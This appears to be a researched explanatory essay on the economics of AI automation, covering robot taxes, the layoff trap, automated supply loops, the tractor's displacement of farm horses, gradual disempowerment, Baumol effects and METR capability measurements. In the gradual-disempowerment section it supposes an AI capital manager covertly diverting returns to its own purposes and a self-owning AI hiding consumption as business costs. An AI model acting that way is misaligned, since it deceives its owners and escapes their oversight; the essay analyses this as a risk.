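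Earlier studies differ on when to tax robots. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises one result that favours a tax during a transition, while displaced workers can't easily change sectors. Another favours subsidising automation at first and taxing it once machines are cheap and inequality is growing. Falk and Tsoukalas expect their proposed tax to shrink as workers find new jobs, but it would have to be permanent if those jobs didn't appear.

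Automated tasks are also hard to define. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics consider robot taxes difficult to define, administer and justify, and that the so-called first robot tax, in South Korea, worked through a tax credit for investment in automation. Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could estimate automation from payroll records and purchases of AI. That seems feasible when a call centre replaces 500 people with software, but much harder when a new firm uses software from the start.

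Most current proposals therefore tax something easier to measure. UMD-Smith (2026) reports that Bill Gates has called for a tax on AI computation to slow automation and pay for retraining. Anil Gupta, a professor at the University of Maryland's Smith business school, replies that hiring data show no disruption, even for entry-level jobs. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found signs of disruption in payroll records for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The investor Mark Cuban and the politician Mallory McMorrow have proposed charges per token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax of about 3 percent on AI companies' revenue from their models.

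These taxes would also fall on AI that helps people do their jobs, and some are far too small to slow automation much. Even if AI companies passed on all of a 3 percent levy, it would add only 0.009 to the cost of each task in the example, when 0.30 is needed, and automation would drop from 65 to about 64 percent. A tax on physical robots is easier to administer, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes it as only a complement to other taxes because it misses work done by software. A national tax could also send business to untaxed foreign models, as the entrepreneur Palmer Luckey has objected. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar risk and suggest international coordination or border charges like those some countries use for carbon emissions.

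### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, AI and people produce the same amount, so total output never changes. When workers spend less, the industry still sells everything it makes, but at a lower price. If spending on its products falls from $100 million to $90 million, customers get the same goods for 10 percent less. Firms lose revenue, but customers whose income hasn't fallen gain from the lower prices, and the model leaves out that gain. The claim that excess automation harms everyone is therefore too strong. The explanation of why firms keep automating still holds, because it depends only on what each firm earns.

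Real output would also grow. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labour's share of income drops from 60 percent to 45 and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent, but the economy grows by 15 percent a year. About two years of such growth would make up for the fall in labour's share, so workers' total income could recover even with many of them unemployed. Firms would then have little reason to worry about losing customers.

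The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When Falk and Tsoukalas instead let owners spend half their profits on them, the competitive rate in the example falls only from 65 to about 61 percent, and the joint-profit rate stays at 35 percent. They also let wages fall as automation spreads, which makes AI less attractive but leaves a gap between the two rates.

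The restriction to a single industry probably matters most. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it understates the externality, because laid-off workers buy less from every other industry too. They are right, and this makes the brake on automation even weaker than five points, since a firm that receives 1 percent of its former employees' spending loses only 1 percent of what they cut. But other industries also receive what owners spend and invest, so whether demand falls across the whole economy depends on the saving, investment and interest rates that Fornaro and Wolf model.

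Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs as a sign of the trap, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They expect this pattern to appear first in industries with many competitors and capable AI, such as customer support and software services. It hasn't appeared in the American economy as a whole, where corporate profits are at a record share of income. Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

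### Would a monopoly or a cartel hold back?

Competition weakens firms' incentive to limit automation, so less competition might restore it. The London Futurists podcast raises this possibility in its notes on an episode about the paper. In the model, a single firm bears the full loss of demand that its automation causes and automates 35 percent of tasks, the same share as seven firms acting together.

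Firms would struggle to limit automation through a cartel. Suppose six of the seven firms agree to automate only 40 percent of their tasks, while the seventh stays at 65 percent. Per 100 tasks, each member gains about 4.8 wages and the outsider gains 9.1. The outsider would gain only 6.1 by joining, so it stays out, and each member would rather be the outsider. Members also can't easily see how much of each other's work AI is doing, and they can't punish a cheating firm by undoing the automation it has already built. Such an agreement would probably also be illegal in many countries.

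An ordinary monopoly would limit its automation much less than the model's single firm, which receives half of everything its workers spend. Suppose one company sells every phone in the country and its workers spend 2 percent of their income on phones. With the other numbers unchanged, ℓ is 0.014 and the company automates 68.6 percent of its tasks, more than the seven competing firms in the example. An owner would have a strong reason to protect demand only if it controlled a large part of the consumer economy.

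Such an owner would have enormous power, because workers would have few other employers, customers would have few other sellers, and governments would face a company able to outspend any opponent. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that people should be talking about the "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly. The owner would also limit automation only while its profits depended on customers' wages, and people would have lost much of their leverage in exchange for that restraint.

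A company with a monopoly on AI itself could slow automation by raising prices, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. If it doubled the price of AI in the layoff example, firms would automate 35 percent of their tasks, the same share as under the tax. But the AI company, rather than the government, would collect the 10.5 wages per 100 tasks.

John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, argues that a tax would not go far enough. He sees the paper as a restatement of Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms into choices that damage the system they depend on. The economist James Crotty extended this idea to investment, arguing that firms often spend heavily on a technology they doubt because they fear rivals getting it first. Ganz concludes that society should coordinate investment and decide publicly where to use AI, though he doubts it will. He adds that countries face the same competitive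 pressure as firms.

Public coordination would solve the cartel's problem, since a government can compel every firm in its territory to take part. How much the government slowed automation would depend on whose income it valued. In the example, a planner who cares only about profits stops automation at 35 percent. A planner who values a dollar of workers' income at 50 cents of profit or more allows none, because the first automated task costs workers 0.70 and gives owners at most 0.35. This second planner is too strict, because the model ignores the benefit of lower prices. But a government is unlikely to give workers' income much weight unless workers can still force it to.

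## Firms that sell only to other firms: does production need human buyers?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms lose sales because the people they lay off are also customers. But many real firms sell only to other firms. A steelmaker, for example, may never sell to a household. If automated firms could keep each other in business, workers could lose their wages without production slowing.

### Steel for robots, robots for steel

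In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. An investment fund run by another algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. In Alexander's simplest case, one firm makes mining robots from steel and sells them to a second firm, which uses them to produce steel and sells it back to the first. The two firms could keep expanding even if no person wanted steel or robots.

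Alexander doubts that such loops would form except by accident. He argues that the first companies had to sell to people, that later ones sold to those companies, and that nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one. He also expects people to remain the ultimate shareholders, even if there are many layers of funds owning other funds. He worries more about long supply chains. If every firm serves its customer slightly imperfectly, the hundredth firm in the chain could be doing something that no person needs.

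The free-market foundation FEE published a reply by the economist Robert Murphy, *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016). Murphy points out that if one unit of steel makes one robot, and one robot yields one unit of steel, the loop earns nothing, and any physical waste would run it down. That is true, but Alexander's example doesn't require a one-for-one loop. If each robot lasts a year and digs enough ore for 1.1 new robots, the loop grows by 10 percent a year and can pay its investors 10 percent. This is physically possible because the ore and energy come from outside the loop.

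Murphy's main objection is that robots can't multiply without permission if people own the ore and other raw materials and can refuse to sell. Owners who do sell will want something in return, so the loop still has to serve a human customer. Murphy adds that prices in general depend on what final customers want. Vineyards, for example, are expensive because people want wine, and a machine could acquire resources only by supplying something their owners wanted.

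This is a good argument against a loop of firms that escapes human ownership by accident, but a weaker one against a loop that people willingly sell their property to. Under Murphy's blog post about the article, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a commenter asked what would stop robots from serving people so efficiently that they could buy all the land and ore. Murphy answered that an owner who programs robots to stop taking commands does so because he wants to, so people would still have chosen the outcome. But people could voluntarily and legally sell their land a little at a time, spend the proceeds and end up living on charity.

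Also, the right to refuse to sell slows a loop only if owners use it. Suppose 20 people own equally good mines. If one refuses to sell ore, the robot company buys from the other 19, and the owner who refused loses the income. Mine owners would have to act together to stop the company, and they would face the same temptation to cheat as firms that agree to limit automation.

### What can replace workers' spending

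Household consumption is about 70 percent of American output, a figure that Kulveit and colleagues use in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If workers spend less, investment, government purchases and net exports can grow, and so can consumption by owners. The following invented example leaves out trade:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 50 | 15 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 75 |
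| Investment | 15 | 165 |
| Government purchases | 15 | 45 |
| **Output** | **100** | **300** |

When output triples from 100 to 300, household consumption rises from 70 to 90, but its share of output falls from 70 percent to 30 percent. Workers consume less than a third of what they did before. Most of what firms sell now goes to other firms, as machines, buildings and computers. The government could also buy a larger share of output, for instance by taxing AI companies to buy weapons. There could still be a slump during the transition if wages fell before other spending rose, as in Citrini's scenario.

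The new pattern can last only if investment keeps paying off. Suppose the capital stock is worth 900, three times output, and a tenth of it wears out each year. Of the 165 invested, 90 replaces worn-out capital and the other 75 enlarges the stock by 8.3 percent. Output then has to grow by 8.3 percent a year too, so each extra dollar of capital has to add about 33 cents to annual output. If owners pay all the taxes, they earn 150 after tax and depreciation, a return of almost 17 percent. They consume half of these earnings and reinvest the rest.

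If new capital added much less than 33 cents, returns would fall and owners might stop investing. If investment fell from 55 to 45 percent of output, demand would fall by 30, and households would have to spend a third more to make up for it. An economy like this would therefore be unusually sensitive to investors' expectations.

In nineteenth-century Britain, adding capital eventually made employers compete for workers. That needn't happen if AI and robots can do nearly all work, including building more AI and robots. Returns on capital could then stay high until land, ore or energy became scarce. Growth without mass consumption is therefore most plausible in an economy where workers have already lost most of their leverage.

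AI investment today is far below the level in the example. Companies may spend $10 trillion or more on data centres through 2032, which is roughly $1.4 trillion a year, or between 4 and 5 percent of current American output. A boom of that size could make up for a fall in household consumption from 70 to about 65 percent of output, but not a fall to 30 percent.

### What happened when farm horses stopped eating

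American farmers lost a huge group of consumers when tractors replaced horses and mules. In 1910, about 27 percent of harvested cropland in the United States fed the country's 24 million horses and mules, according to *Historical Statistics of the United States*. These animals pulled the ploughs used to grow their own feed. The Ohio State University professor G. W. McCuen, quoted by Dahlstrom in *After the Tractor Wars*, called this a vicious cycle of growing crops to feed horses to grow more crops. Until tractors ended it, this cycle was partly a closed loop like Alexander's.

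*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives the most detailed account of the change from horses and mules to tractors. Feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland at its peak in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had grazed, mainly for cattle. Tractors provided 11 percent of the pulling power on farms in 1920, about 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960.

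All this land now produced food for people, and Olmstead and Rhode think this almost surely pushed down crop and livestock prices. They add that it contributed to the farm crisis between the wars and to the pressure for government farm programmes. They don't estimate how much it lowered prices, and the effect would be hard to separate from other causes. Prices had already crashed after the First World War, when fewer than 4 percent of farms had a tractor.

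People at the time noticed the lost demand. In a newspaper report, *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss*, Wayne Dinsmore, secretary of the Horse Association of America, blamed cars, trucks and tractors for farmers' losses. His association raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months. Its supporters included grain marketers as well as farriers and vets, according to a chapter by the historian George Ellenberg that Miller reprints in *Book Review: Mule South to Tractor South*. The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation advised farmers to use more horses and fewer tractors, because horses would eat some of the surplus grain. A newspaper editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, replied that by this logic farmers should go back to oxen, because oxen work more slowly, so farmers would need more of them and they would eat even more.

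A farmer who followed the advice would also have paid for a benefit that went almost entirely to others. A mature horse ate the crop of about three acres, so a farmer who kept four horses to support the price of grain would have used up the crop of 12 of the roughly 350 million acres nationwide, with no visible effect on the price. Firms that keep staff to protect consumer demand have the same problem.

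Falling demand for feed did slow the spread of tractors in one way, by making horses cheaper to keep. Feed was the main expense of using horses, and its price fell as tractors spread. Horses also lost more than half their real value between 1915 and 1925. Because the market was national, tractors in one region made horses more competitive in another. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but the price of a horse had already halved in five years. Some California tractor dealers shipped trade-in horses to the South. Handloom weavers had slowed the spread of the power loom in much the same way, because their labor became cheaper.

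Low farm incomes also delayed the spread of tractors, but only briefly. Manufacturers sold a record 203,207 in 1920, but after farm prices crashed they built only 73,200 in 1921, by Dahlstrom's figures. Ford then cut the price of its Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes booming sales for the rest of the decade at Ford and the one large competitor that matched the cut. Lost feed demand can't have caused much of the 1920 crash, since horses and mules were still eating almost as much as before. But the episode shows that farmers bought fewer machines when their incomes fell, and that lower prices soon revived sales.

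It is hard to say how many years cheap horses added to the transition, because early tractors could do fewer jobs than horses, which also slowed it. The first tractor that could cultivate between rows of growing crops came out only in 1924. Many farmers kept using the horses they had, so the working stock shrank much more slowly than new investment in horses. By the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new pulling power in most years, and breeders were raising far too few foals to replace the animals that died. The number of horses at work was therefore a poor guide to their future, as employment among handloom weavers was in 1825.

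The horse case shows that producers can lose a large source of demand without output falling, but it can't show that production would survive without human demand. Horses didn't earn or spend money. Their owners bought the feed as a cost of production, so eliminating it made farming more efficient, and people were there to eat the extra food. If AI replaced most workers, the lost customers would be the people the economy had been producing for, and someone else would have to want the output.

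Farmers, who had land and votes, got government programmes, while horses depended on their owners' goodwill. That goodwill was considerable. Few of the horses that left farms in 1940 went to slaughter, and many farmers kept old animals they no longer needed. But the number of horses and mules on farms fell from almost 27 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960, because goodwill towards existing horses didn't give anyone a reason to breed new ones.

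### If people own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* bases its main economic objection on the fact that people, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them. If human work becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can use AI to invest for them, so they don't need to be clever to keep up. Power would be severely concentrated, but some people would still have a lot of it.

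This holds even if AI systems earn wages, according to the critique, because AI is so easy to copy. Suppose an AI system earns $5 an hour and its chips cost $2 an hour to rent. Others will run more copies until competition pushes its pay down towards $2, all of which goes to the chips' owner, leaving the AI nothing to save. Econlib reports a similar conclusion from a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, in which people continue to live well while far more numerous machines earn only enough to keep running.

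A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the comments that companies also face competition, yet some still make a profit, reinvest it and become dominant. An AI system with a lasting advantage could do the same if it were allowed to own property. According to the critique, competition probably wouldn't push people to grant this right, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. But owners might grant it for other reasons, such as sympathy for AI systems. Alexander suggests that a rich philanthropist might set up a self-running charity to fund mathematics. He expects such organizations to matter little because they would hold perhaps 0.1 percent of the money.

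That share might not stay small. In the earlier example, owners earn almost 17 percent and consume half of it, so their wealth grows by 8.3 percent a year. A self-owning AI that reinvests everything would grow at the full 17 percent. If it started with 0.1 percent of all capital and returns never fell, it would own half after a little over 90 years. People would be vastly richer than at the start, so their disempowerment would be relative, not absolute. A 50 percent tax on the AI's income, which the critique describes as easy to impose, would cut its growth to 8.3 percent and keep its share constant. The co-author thinks such a tax would be as hard to collect as corporate tax, because a machine can make its own consumption hard to distinguish from its business costs.

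AI systems could also gain influence without owning anything. Suppose capital earns 8 percent a year, but the AI managing it diverts 2 percentage points to its own purposes in a way the owner can't easily detect. After 50 years, the owner has only about 39 percent of what an honest manager would have produced. The critique's author described a more extreme version when he tried to make the best case for gradual disempowerment. In that version, people have to use AI systems that divert over 99 percent of the value to compete at all. He found the case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought the scenario unlikely because people could use AI to improve AI's alignment.

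Kulveit compares future owners to the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say over those taxes. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the comparison fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one. The objection is historically fair, but a shareholder has fewer means of resisting than a king did. A shareholder who distrusts the AI running a company can only replace it with another AI or accept lower profits.

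### Who owns enough to matter

For most people, the strongest reply is that they own very little. Losing savings is also more dangerous for someone who can't work. A worker who is robbed can earn the money again, as one co-author points out, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. People who live entirely on capital therefore need the state to protect their property more than workers do, at a time when the state depends on them less.

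People would also need to own the right assets. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that the English aristocracy had all the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. This fits Allen's estimates, in which part of capital's gain came out of the landowners' share. A family whose wealth is in a house and a pension could similarly stay solvent while its share of the economy shrank. In the discussion under the critique, a co-author noted that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were then private. The critique's defenders answer that such rules shut out AI investors too, so they concentrate wealth among well-connected people.

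Automation can make ownership more valuable, which gives it one clear advantage over wages as a source of leverage. The owner of a copper mine or a power station can charge more as the number of machines grows. A small group that controlled something scarce could slow the growth of AI considerably by refusing to sell, but it would give up a great deal of money and would mainly be protecting its own position.

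Small shareholders have little of this power. Someone with $50,000 in an index fund earns $2,500 a year at a 5 percent return. That income would soften the loss of a job, but it wouldn't let the person stop a company from automating, and the fund's manager usually casts the shareholder votes. People who own nothing get none of the protection that capital provides unless the state gives them some through taxes or a public fund, and they need political power to secure that.

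## The American economy since 1950: how tasks that resist automation hold back growth

As long as some essential work requires people, most people have more influence through their jobs than through a few company shares. Such work tends to become a larger part of the economy as machines improve, and it holds back growth. Whether it also protects people's leverage depends on how long it requires people and how many can do it.

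### Baumol's musicians

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen studied why orchestras and theatres were always short of money. A string quartet still needs four players and takes as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need less and less labour per item. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would leave for better-paid jobs. Concerts therefore keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, a pattern known as the Baumol effect.

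In a 1967 article Baumol extended the argument to the whole economy. Suppose one person can make ten chairs a day or give one concert, and people want ten chairs for every concert. Half the workforce then makes chairs. If chair-making becomes ten times as productive, 91 percent of workers give concerts, and total output rises by only 82 percent. The next tenfold improvement adds 9 percent. Growth slows towards the rate at which productivity in concerts rises, which is roughly zero.

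William Nordhaus tested these predictions in a 2008 paper, using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow productivity growth clearly had rising relative prices, and their output grew more slowly. As they became a bigger part of the economy, annual productivity growth across the economy fell by roughly half a percentage point. Nordhaus also found that when an industry became more productive, its customers got most of the benefit through lower prices, while wages there barely changed. Workers in industries with slow productivity growth therefore shared in the country's rising pay but didn't earn a premium for being hard to replace.

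Nordhaus later asked whether computing was about to end this pattern and set off runaway growth. Most of his tests, published in 2021, suggested it wasn't, but his data predated today's AI.

### Unlimited computing, limited output

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies Baumol's idea to tasks instead of industries. In its model, production needs many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution between them is well below one, at 0.3 in the main version). Every task is therefore a weak link, and even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves output finite because the others limit it.

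The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts worked. Computing is a more useful example for economics. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. As computing got cheaper, computers' share of American business income fell, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it. The decline is decent evidence that the elasticity of substitution is below one, though the boom in AI data centres could reverse it.

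By the same logic, unlimited AI would raise output surprisingly little. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of it would raise output by only 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that an infinite supply of all the cognitive work people do now, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 percent with their elasticity of 0.3. Their estimate leaves out anything the displaced office workers might produce in other jobs.

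### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023 to find out how much automation contributed to past growth. They also study farming from 1950 and four industries from 1987: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. They try to explain total factor productivity, the part of output that doesn't come from using more labour and capital. In private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year.

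No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti had Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, work through the literature. It listed at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how far machines had taken over each one by a given date. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

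Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task still left to people. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly.

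When machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them and get more of each done. With an elasticity of 0.3, losing 1.7 percent of tasks a year raises the effective productivity of labour by about 2.4 percent a year. It actually rose by 2.3 percent, so all other sources of growth, including people getting better at individual tasks, contributed −0.1 percent. Better machines must therefore explain all the growth. Since 35 percent of income went to machines on average, their productivity at a given task must have grown about 3.6 points a year faster than people's. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector and 9.5 in the computer industry.

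Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at this pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that by 2023 they made up almost none of total costs, like the chairs in Baumol's economy, so further improvements would hardly have mattered. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower.

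The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. It falls to 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. The dates from Deep Research matter even more. Halving its estimate of how fast machines took over tasks reduces the gap between machines and people in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little to attribute to automation. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and describe the March 2026 figures as preliminary. Their February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the minimum gap at 5 points, and they released another version in November. The general claim that growth required machines to keep moving into new tasks is more secure than any of these numbers.

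### Growth of 2.5 percent, or an explosion

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model under two alternative assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, growth looks the same whether machines will eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need people. The two cases then diverge, and if some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

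If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This is not a forecast, because land and energy would run short first. The fast version also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, while actual American growth has been much closer to the slow version. Jones and Tonetti treat the two versions as extremes, with the real transition probably between them.

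### An example with free machines

A simplified version of the model shows what weak links do for workers. Suppose there are many equally important tasks, the elasticity between them is 0.5, and at first people do all of them. Whenever a machine takes over a task, it does an unlimited amount of it for nothing. With this elasticity,

output = 1 ÷ the average of (1 ÷ the amount of each task)

At the start, people do one unit of each task, so output is 1. When machines do an unlimited amount of half the tasks, those tasks add zero to the average, because one divided by an unlimited amount is zero. If the displaced workers move to the other half, people do two units of each remaining task. The average is then ½ × ½ = ¼, so output is 4. Since machines are free, all income goes to workers, and their wages also rise fourfold.

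| Tasks machines do | Output if displaced workers move | Output if they can't | Pay for the remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the gains are smaller, about 2.7-fold when machines do half the tasks and 27-fold when they do nine-tenths. In either case, when a machine takes over the last task, people have nothing scarce left to supply, and this support for wages disappears.

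Weak links slow growth in the example, since unlimited free work in half of all tasks raises output only fourfold. They limit how much each step of automation raises output, but they don't directly affect how quickly the steps follow each other. Output would grow by about 4 percent a year if machines took 35 years to take over half the tasks, and by about 22 percent a year if they took seven.

Weak links also raise pay for the remaining human work. Who receives that pay depends on whether displaced workers can move into those jobs. If they can't, the people already doing the work still earn four times as much, but the displaced half of the workforce earns nothing. An accountant who loses her job to AI doesn't benefit from high pay for electricians unless she can become one. Pay can also fall if machines are only slightly cheaper than people, because automation then raises productivity only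 a little.

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses weak links to explain why. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans makes their other work more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car does nearly everything they do.

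The effect on leverage is harder to judge. When machines do 90 percent of the tasks in the example, a strike by the people who do the rest would stop all production. Jones makes a related point about security: a hacker could do great harm by attacking a single weak link. A government would also have to listen to the remaining workers, since all taxable income would be theirs. In this respect, weak links increase the leverage of anyone who can still do essential work, rather than only slowing its loss.

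But very few people might have that leverage, and it wouldn't give them every kind of influence. If the only tasks left to humans were nursing, repairs and childcare, people would no longer be needed as officials, analysts, managers or soldiers. They could still demand high pay, but they would have less say in how organisations made decisions.

The labour share would give almost no warning, because cheap machines account for little of total spending. In the warehouse example, it stays at 100 percent until a machine takes over the last task. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks done by people fell from about 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, while labour's share of private business income fell only from 65 percent to 58 percent.

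### High pay makes the remaining work worth automating

Suppose a robot that can rewire a building costs $200,000 a year and an electrician costs $80,000, so nobody buys the robot. If automation elsewhere raises the electrician's pay to $320,000, the same robot saves $120,000 a year, even though robots haven't improved. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can eventually take over every task they are able to do because wages rise until capital is cheaper.

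The high pay that gives workers in a weak link their leverage also increases demand for machines that can do their work and encourages research into building them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a new idea in Jones and Tonetti's model improves machines across all tasks, whereas companies would in practice aim research at the bottlenecks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises research which similarly implies that people who work on bottleneck tasks may face the highest risk of automation.

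High pay doesn't mean that a job will soon disappear. Surgeons have long been expensive, and despite the incentive to replace them, no one has built a machine that can. But if the obstacle is mostly cost or lack of research, high pay reduces the time that a weak link protects anyone.

### How fast AI is taking over tasks

The main dispute is whether past automation is a good guide to AI. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. In his view, the elasticity matters much less once the weak links are no longer human. For example, energy might still limit growth after 2030, but that would benefit the owners of power stations rather than workers.

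Coey adds that the model can't represent AI that improves AI, because it treats all ideas alike. He also suggests counting AI systems as digital workers whose number grows with investment, which would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, provides some evidence on AI research itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI does some of the research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check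 much of this. If the assessment is right, AI research has fewer human weak links than Jones and Tonetti assume for research in general.

METR's most recent measurements also show very fast progress in AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, by contrast, the set of tasks left to people halves in about 41 years at the pace of private business and in about 17 years at the pace of the computer industry.

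These numbers measure different things, and converting one into the other requires a strong assumption. One such assumption is that office tasks range from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, with equally many tasks in each doubling of length. That range contains about 17 doublings, so at METR's pace AI would become able to do another fifth of all office tasks every year. It would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a full working year in less than two years. On this assumption, the historical pace of automation is far too low an estimate for work done on a computer.

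But the doublings are probably not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time varies by less than 10 percent across methods, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

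A bigger problem is that employers usually need more than a 50 percent success rate on tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies report.

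A factor of 40 is only a little over five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam answers that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening. If he is right, messy real work is a weak link, and people may still be needed for their judgement well after AI can do the checkable parts of their jobs.

Economists who accept that AI is improving extremely fast can still expect moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Jones, who took a job at Anthropic in June 2026 after finishing his article, thinks growth could pass 5 percent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. Both views allow for rapid automation of office work,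 because growth can stay moderate as long as enough other tasks are slow to automate.

### Robots, legal rules and slow reorganisation

Physical work is the most obvious weak link. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that will likely need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It argues that robots' software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, so the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. The slow progress of self-driving cars is a reason for caution about this forecast. Jones points out that driverless cars crossed a desert course in the 2005 DARPA race, yet more than 20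 years later people still do most of the driving.

Robots also have to be built, whereas software can be copied. If factories made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made 63 million after six years. Manufacturing could therefore add several years to the transition, but it wouldn't add decades unless materials or energy ran short. During those years, workers with practical skills would have considerable leverage, and displaced office workers would have a reason to retrain.

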